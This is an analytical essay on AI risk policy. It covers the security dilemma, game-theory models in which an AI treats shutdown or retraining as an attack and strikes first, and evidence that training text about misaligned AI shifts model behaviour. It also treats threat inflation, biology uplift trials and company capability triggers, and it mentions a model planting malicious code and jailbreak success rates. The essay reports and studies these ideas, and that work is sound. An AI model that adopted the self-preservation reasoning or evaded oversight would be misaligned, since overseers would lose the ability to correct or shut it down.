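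Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offence has the advantage over defence and whether the two can be told apart. Offence has the advantage when taking territory is easier than holding it, or when there is an advantage in striking first. Some military preparations are easy to classify. Fixed forts can't be used to invade, for example, while heavy mobile artillery is especially useful for breaking through them. Where the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts acquiring offensive weapons.

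| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is still possible | Safest |

Leaders act on their beliefs about these variables, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought whoever attacked first would gain a huge advantage. But trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to the defence, and Jervis thought leaders who had known this would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

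Mines at a river crossing are among the most defensive weapons, so they should provoke the neighbour much less than guns that could shell its depots. But a government can also worry too much about provoking others. The British had decided that the First World War resulted partly from a needless spiral of fear, and Jervis thought this made them too ready to believe Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate.

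### The strategic route

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, models humans and advanced AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. In the model, each side tries to make its attacks permanent, because a damaged opponent might recover and retaliate.

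| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the other side holds back, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back earns 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if both had held back. This result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has little more to lose.

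This result is grimmer than the security dilemma because the AI in this game would attack even if it were certain that people would leave it alone. It gains more from winning than from peace. Treating it as hostile would be accurate and would not provoke any attack that it wasn't already going to make.

Fear of being attacked matters more when there is less to gain from attacking. Suppose an unopposed attack earns only 2,500 because the fighting destroys so much. Both sides then prefer peace, and each should attack only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. In this version, threatening to delete an AI could lead it to attack when it otherwise would have had no reason to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AI might take this form, but they chose the other game partly because it is harder to escape.

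#### Rights as a remedy

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both sides have gained more than the 5,000 either could have won by attacking.

A simple right not to be deleted would be less reliable. The AI would prefer obedience to rebellion only if it received more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both can be satisfied if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would go on keeping a promise that cost them money, whereas both sides gain from trade.

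However, the trading argument depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein don't account for future gains usually counting for less than present ones. They say that doing so would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. Very frequent trades would largely solve this problem, since little time would pass between them.

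Trade between states also has a mixed record of preventing war. Jervis thought that the gains from it were rarely, if ever, enough to do so, and noted that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade favors peace, including a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite.

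Even if a scheme of rights succeeded, either side might still attack out of fear. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side in the long run, a player who sees more than about a 9% chance of being attacked should attack first. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to about 83%. The scheme would therefore make hostility matter where it previously made no difference, and people would need to avoid looking as if they were about to attack.

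Rights might also make a later conflict worse, because an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed people. For this reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They think privacy would make it harder for humans to estimate what the systems could do, and wars are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win.

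#### Why bargaining might fail

Wars are wasteful, so two rational enemies should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If each has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

Using Fearon's work on why states fail to reach such settlements, Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives three reasons why humans and AI might fail too:

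- **They may disagree about who would win**, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.
- **The balance of power may keep shifting.** If AI systems are growing stronger, neither side can trust a bargain to last, and humans may want to fight while they still have the advantage.
- **They may lack obvious limits to observe.** Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither.

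Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, along with more unusual steps such as giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. Someone who followed the capabilities rule would also want the first two measures. In his model, better measurement and slower growth make war less likely, so precautions against AI do not always increase the risk of conflict.

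#### What the models assume about AI

Both papers concern AI systems with roughly human-level power that can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. The papers also assume that such a system counts being shut down or retrained as a loss. People disagree about whether current models have any stable aims, and a system without them has no interests that hostile treatment could threaten.

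Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that today's systems are too weak for their model to apply, because people can turn them off. That is slightly less reassuring now that METR has concluded that AI companies' own agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which a few agents run without permission. But such a deployment would be far from a rival power that could fight humanity for control of the world's resources.

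A developer can also try to train an AI to accept shutdown and correction. If the training works, the AI no longer sees being shut down as a loss, so it has no defensive reason to strike first. It might still attack for gain if its other goals conflicted with people's. The developer would also have to test whether the training had worked, and a dangerous system might pass those tests.

### The training route

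Hostile expectations could also affect a model that has no interests to defend. A model learns what AI systems are like from its training text, and a good deal of that text, from novels to safety research, is about AI that deceives its makers and seizes power. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such writing might help make its own predictions come true. A model trained on many texts in which AI systems lie to people may be more likely to lie when it plays an AI system. This fits the view of Marks and his colleagues that the assistant is a character learned from text.

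Researchers at Anthropic had already tested a narrower version of this idea. In an experiment published in January 2025, they trained models on invented documents saying that Claude often engages in reward hacking. The models became more inclined to reward hack, even though the documents only discussed the behaviour and did not demonstrate it. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

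In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a broader experiment. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), varied how much of the early training text described AI systems behaving well or badly, and measured how often the models favoured misaligned actions. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models favour such actions noticeably more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

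This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can change a model's disposition, because the researchers controlled the training text. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in frontier models, which are far larger and go through much more elaborate later training. A model's answers to test questions may also differ from what it does with real tools. And because the researchers added relevant documents in bulk, the result does not show that one alarming report has a measurable effect.

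The large improvement came from adding good examples, which developers can do without asking anyone to stop writing about danger. They can also filter out some of the worst training text. Asking safety researchers to keep quiet would be a poor substitute, because developers need to know about failures such as those in the insecure-code experiments.

### Which precautions carry the cost

Jervis's distinction between forts and heavy artillery can usefully be applied to AI systems, even though they aren't states. A closed network or a spending limit prevents a system from doing certain kinds of harm without threatening to destroy it. Tests resemble inspections, which Jervis thought could ease the security dilemma by relieving immediate worries and warning of later dangers.

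The table applies this distinction to common precautions. Its middle column matters only for a system that has lasting aims and knows about the precaution.

| Precaution | Could it provoke the system? | Could it teach hostility through training text? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and monitoring | Probably little; better measurement reduces the risk of misjudged strength | Only if developers train on large amounts of text about the failures |
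| Limits on tools, data and network access | Somewhat, if they block its aims; less than a threat to destroy it | Little, if people describe them as ordinary security |
| Stronger defences at hospitals and banks | Very little | Very little |
| Retraining or shutdown | Yes, if it values its present goals or its survival | Little in itself |
| Threats to delete AI systems as enemies | Yes | Possibly, if widely repeated |
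| Writing that presents all AI as an enemy | Possibly, if the system takes it as a sign of what people will do | Yes in small models; the effect on frontier models is uncertain |

Most of the precautions that are easy to adopt are near the top of the table, and people can justify them without calling anyone an enemy. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment isn't accusing its staff of theft. A developer can likewise truthfully tell a model that its access is limited because people cannot yet check its judgement well enough.

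Some proposals are closer to offensive weapons. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might build a system able to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, so that an AI that attacked would lose something it valued. The threat could deter an AI that reasoned as they assume in their model. It would not prevent accidents, and a false alarm could be very expensive.

Retraining and shutdown are harder to avoid. Salib and Goldstein count both as attacks, but developers also use them to correct models that have gone wrong. A developer who gave them up to reassure a model would be relying on its disposition, which current tests cannot establish well enough. The risk of provoking models is a better reason to test and correct them early, while they are still too weak to resist, than to give up retraining and shutdown.

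## Does the Cold War record suggest that AI risk is exaggerated?

During the missile gap, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. People who warn about AI might be making the same kind of mistake, so we should ask what caused the Cold War errors and whether the same causes are at work now.

### Inflation and honest error

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than a fair reading of the evidence supports. An estimate can be much too high without being inflated, because the evidence available at the time may have pointed the wrong way. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of inflation, any one of which separates it from ordinary caution:

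- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible
- worst-case claims about many questions that have little to do with one another
- a double standard in judging evidence, which favours the worst case
- circular reasoning

Kaufmann thought the American government's case for invading Iraq met all four criteria. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Kaufmann blamed senior officials, not the intelligence agencies. That seems too generous to the agencies, since a commission has since found that they were wrong about the weapons. But the agencies did judge in October 2002 that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked, and officials kept describing him as a madman whom nobody could deter.

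People can make the same mistakes about AI. Suppose a catastrophe scenario requires five things: capabilities grow quickly, and a model hides its aims, evades monitoring, copies itself and defeats defences. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the scenario has about a 3% chance. A planner may still want to prepare for it, but someone who presents all five as certain is exaggerating the threat.

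Suspicion of evaluation awareness can lead to circular reasoning. If people take a bad test result as proof that a model is dangerous, and a good result as proof that it recognised the test, no result can count in its favour. It is often reasonable to suspect that a model recognised a test, but anyone who does should be able to name a result that would weaken that suspicion.

### Estimators with a stake

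The Air Force made the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to gain most from them. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association thinks such conflicts of interest are common. For example, governments often hire firms to assess a foreign country's missile defences when those firms could later win contracts for weapons to overcome them. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that exaggerated claims meet little resistance because the benefits go to a few organised groups, while the costs are spread so widely that hardly anyone organises to object.

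AI developers also have a stake in the answer, and they run many of the tests of their own models and announce the results. A company that calls its model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors and military customers. Strict rules may also benefit a large company if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

But a developer can also profit from understating danger, because a reassuring result lets it release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. The security company Socket accused OpenAI of something like this when the announcement of GPT-6 Astra left out less flattering independent findings.

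Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a smaller example. Before releasing Beam, the company tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The trial had few participants, one of whom had a very unusual result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection stated these limits, yet concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A small trial with erratic results can't support that conclusion, and shows at most that Reflection didn't detect any help.

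A developer's stake is a good reason to distrust its estimate, but it doesn't reliably show whether the estimate is too high or too low. The Air Force's bias was easier to predict because it had little to gain from a low figure.

### From "could" to "will"

During the missile gap, many people assumed the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. Similar reasoning continued after the Cold War. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could deploy intercontinental missiles within five years. An official estimate the next year gave both possible and likely outcomes, but it put the possible ones first, including an Iranian test in the second half of the following decade, which did not happen.

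With AI, people can go wrong at an earlier step, before they ask whether anyone will use a model to do harm. They first have to ask whether a model that does well on a test would be much help to someone attempting the real task. The first Soviet intercontinental rocket also did well in tests, but it made a poor weapon.

#### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on this question comes from biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. This seemed to imply that a beginner with such a model could do work that used to require years of training.

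Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials they needed.

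Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of the internet group. The models were worse at DNA assembly, where they often produced the wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner how to handle cells without contaminating them.

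AI may still have helped. People with AI help got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. But the results could rule out some of the larger claims. If AI help had given novices a 27% chance of success, about 21 of the 77 should have finished. Only four did, which is far too few to be explained by bad luck.

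The study's other limits could make it overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and carry out the steps as one project, which would be harder. But he might have more than eight weeks, and might learn to use the models better than these participants did. Two-fifths of the AI group, for example, never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

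The models are also old by the standards of the field. No equivalent trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026, and Reflection reported in November that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. The evidence therefore does not support confident claims that current models would or would not help a beginner in the laboratory.

#### Where scores may be a better guide

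The gap between tests and practice is smaller when the work is done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. Part of the difficulty in the laboratory trial seems to have been the manual work.

A sceptic can fairly cite the laboratory trial against claims about novices and viruses, but it is weak evidence against claims about hacking, because a model can do the whole job of hacking itself. During a test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps experienced biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

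### Secret evidence

Secrecy made the mistaken belief in a missile gap harder to correct. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND. He and his colleagues had clearance to read the secret estimates, which made them more confident than outsiders but no more accurate. "My clearances had been my undoing", he wrote. When the corrected figures arrived in 1961, the government classified them above top secret, so most people who had believed in the gap could not learn that it was imaginary.

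AI developers keep their models and many test results secret, and armed forces classify how they use the models. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this combined secrecy lets developers set the acceptable level of risk without independent scrutiny.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen might help the next person. But an outsider who is told only that the full evidence is too dangerous to publish can't tell whether the company is being careful, exaggerating, or hiding a worse result. Hong and colleagues took a middle course. They asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to weigh the risks of publication, and then published their methods and results in detail.

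### The penalty for estimating too high

An analyst who overestimates a danger may never face consequences for the mistake. The United States did not slow its missile programme even after satellites showed that the missile gap did not exist. AI developers could escape correction in a similar way. If a company warns that its model might help terrorists, adds safeguards and sees no attack, it can say that the safeguards worked.

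Forecasts with numbers and dates are one way to hold people to account. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before seeing them. The group included 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

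| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected too much of AI. They also expected too much of the novices who worked without it, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is. By Kaufmann's first test, a company that had predicted a doubling of success before the trial would have been wrong but not guilty of inflation, since the superforecasters expected the same. If the company repeated the prediction afterwards without mentioning the trial, it would be applying a double standard.

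The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% when they learned the results. A 0.2% chance of a trillion dollars of damage is an expected loss of $2 billion, enough to justify cheap precautions even if AI adds only a small part of the risk.

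Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores rather than overestimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that recent results on standard tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's overall impact in the previous nine months.

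These findings are compatible, because models may be improving faster than experts expect while ordinary people are slower than experts expect at turning the improvement into results. That is a reason to give a frightening test score less weight today, but it is a poor reason to assume that later scores will deserve less weight too. American officials who were determined not to repeat the exaggeration of the missile gap underestimated the next Soviet build-up.

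### A rival's AI or AI itself?

The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, not about what one nuclear warhead would do to a city. So the analogy applies most directly to claims about another country's AI capabilities, and someone can reject those claims while believing that AI is extremely dangerous.

Haydn Belfield takes roughly this position in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He warned people who worry about AI that they might support a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, because they believed a rival was about to build it first. The programme he had in mind would spend about 0.4% of American national income, or $84 billion, a year. If the rival was not racing, the programme would only bring the danger closer.

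Belfield's two historical examples are the missile gap and the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first, but the Nazis had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons.

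Ellsberg also noticed that the Soviets could have built many more than their four missiles in the years when a surprise attack might have worked, but had not. This led him to doubt his assumption that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest. A planner who looked only at what the Soviets could do would have missed this evidence about their intentions.

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight and had chosen cases that suited his argument. The United States also underestimated its rival when it expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. He agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start work, given what they knew in 1939. His argument is stronger for the later period, when hardly anyone stopped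 work after better information arrived.

Claims about a rival's AI are particularly easy to inflate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) notes that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons, and cites the AI expert Missy Cummings's argument that a country could fake an advance fairly easily. The article also dismissed fears of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. That judgment dates from 2022, so a reader in late 2026 would need newer evidence. An article in Lawfare adds that a race may not produce a lasting lead, because knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

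#### When fear lowers standards

Khlaaf and West argue that exaggerating the danger has led to too little caution in military AI, although people usually assume that exaggeration leads to too much. If officials believe that the country which adopts AI fastest will dominate the others, they will see safety checks as a way to fall behind. The US Defense Department accepted much of this reasoning in its AI strategy of January 2026.

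Khlaaf and West contrast this with nuclear power, whose safety standards also date from an arms race. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, proposed that a nuclear plant should expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death of no more than about one in 10,000. He thought engineers should calculate such risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers do both jobs, and that they give no probability when they promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe."

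This is a good criticism of how governments buy AI. But Khlaaf and West blame the lower standards on talk of extinction as well as talk of a race, and the two can lead to opposite policies. Belfield fears advanced AI and therefore opposes racing to build it. Khlaaf and West also dismissed claims about the autonomy of AI systems as speculative, a position that was easier to defend in 2025 than after the incidents of 2026, though none of those came close to a catastrophe.

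Each kind of exaggeration tends to cause a different mistake. A government that overestimates its rival's AI capabilities will probably build faster and test less. One that overestimates the usefulness of its own AI may rely on it too soon. One that exaggerates the danger of AI itself may restrict harmless systems.

### Who could do the counting?

Analysts settled the missile gap dispute by counting Soviet launchers in satellite photographs. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be tests of current models that measure something close to actual harm or benefit, run by people with no stake in the outcome.

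Some of this exists. AISI and METR publish findings that developers do not always welcome. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, took money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But it registered its main measure of success before participants began work, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI, which made the result hard to manipulate.

Such trials are affordable. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), put the cost of this one at $1.9 million, about the same as developing some of the leading biology tests. Finding people able to run them is harder, since this trial took a team of four more than a year. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

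The United States photographed Soviet missile sites by satellite without asking, but independent testers generally need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and luck or espionage to examine a rival country's. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location of large computing centres. These signs might expose a crash programme but would reveal little about what its models could do.

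The other problem is that evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. A photograph of a half-built launch site was useful for months, but four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. The METR post proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The post acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards when the results arrive. A company cannot do that once it has published its model for anyone to download.

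## How do capability triggers work in company policies and law?

A capability trigger is a rule, set in advance, that an AI developer must add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a stated capability. It is meant to make developers act on the results of capability tests. Leading AI companies began to adopt such triggers voluntarily in 2023, and legislators in Europe and the United States have since written parts of the idea into law.

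### The steps of a trigger

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gave an early and clear account of the idea. Holden Karnofsky had helped develop it the year before, and he later joined Anthropic. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. People who disagree about AI can make the same promise. Someone who expects X within a year expects to need the protections soon, while someone who thinks X will never arrive expects to pay for little more than tests.

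The first step in setting a capability trigger is to describe a route to serious harm. In the main example in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a person with no relevant expertise wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, and an AI model takes the place of the expert adviser he lacks. Karnofsky looked for dangers with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. He left out dangers that are cheap to prevent, because developers can take those precautions at once and keep triggers for precautions that are too expensive to take before they are needed.

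Next, the developer names the capability that the route depends on, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here the tripwire is the ability to advise an amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of success. The wording matters because it sets the baseline for comparison. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test for biology is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with last year's models, each new model could be slightly more helpful than the last without any of them crossing the line.

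The third step is testing. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which amateurs would try to make the weapon with and without the model. Researchers can instead give amateurs harmless tasks of similar difficulty, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat, to learn where advice helps most. Most tests are much easier to run than these. A developer may just ask the model questions about biology, since a model that can't answer them probably can't guide a beginner through the work.

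Testers have to try hard to draw out a model's abilities, because attackers will too. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests, at their highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

The developer then compares the result with the threshold. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when a model seems close to the tripwire rather than waiting until the model has clearly reached it. The buffer may need to be wide, because scores can rise quickly between models. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A developer that had tested only these two models,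 and had planned to start building protections at 50%, would have started late.

Finally, the developer applies the safeguards or halts. In Karnofsky's example, even determined users must be unable to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer that can't ensure both should not release the model or even store it.

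### What the companies have promised

The table compares three company policies. OpenAI's has been under revision since August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version of September 2025 |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Levels of ability in chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, and automated research | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, and reasoning that could undermine human control |
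| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, with oversight by the board | Internal safety councils |
| What follows | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must be | Safeguards and published risk reports; a pause only under limited conditions | Protection of the weights, limits on use, and a written argument that release is safe |

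These policies cover only extreme dangers. OpenAI's policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025 because persuasion did not fit these criteria, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. So a company's choice of which dangers to cover can matter as much as where it sets each threshold.

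All three companies have their own staff decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's safety group can recommend against releasing a model, but the company's leaders can reject the advice.

#### What Anthropic dropped

As Karnofsky describes it, Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to pause release and development whenever it could not meet the safety standard that a model's capabilities required. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers will set the pace if careful ones stop while others carry on.

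The argument is reasonable, and a realist would recognise it, since no company can make its rivals stop. But the new promise is weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The promise also depends partly on what competitors' models can do, so outsiders can no longer tell from Anthropic's test results alone whether the company should pause.

OpenAI's framework has a similar but milder clause. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it announces the change, remains more protective than the other developer, and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

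Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some evidence of good faith, but the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose not to delay next time.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

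OpenAI has taken hacking capability through every level of its framework. A model reaches the High level if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, although it did not have definite proof that the model had reached that threshold. The model therefore needed protections against misuse before its release and stronger security for its weights. Large-scale use inside the company also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

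On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. It acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, which is much more cautious than waiting for proof that the model had crossed it.

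OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These delays were partly a response to a July incident involving other models, so they can't be attributed to the capability trigger alone. They still show how burdensome the precautions had become. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

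On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers.

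Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale, did not prevent Astra's release. The release may not have breached the framework, which allows a Critical model to be released if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But the 2025 text set no standard for what those safeguards must achieve. OpenAI had committed to halting further development until it specified one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 28 September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI can answer that it had set stricter requirements in practice, but outsiders still had no published standard for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient.

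OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past filters and monitoring. Reasonable people could disagree about whether these protections together are enough.

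The case also gives some support to triggers, because OpenAI accepted delays and costs and kept tightening its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from training to use by staff, and again before its public release. It also reports that OpenAI had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

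### What the laws use instead

The main laws on frontier models decide which developers have duties mainly by how much computation they use to train a model. These laws do not name a dangerous ability and require a halt when a model reaches it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties for a model below the threshold.

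The law can also change which dangers a company tracks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a category similar to manipulation, from its voluntary framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, explain how they set their capability thresholds, and follow what they have published. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has similar thresholds. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue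 threshold.

A revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to build AI far more capable than people, raised billions of dollars before it had a product, so it could train a very capable model while it still had no revenue.

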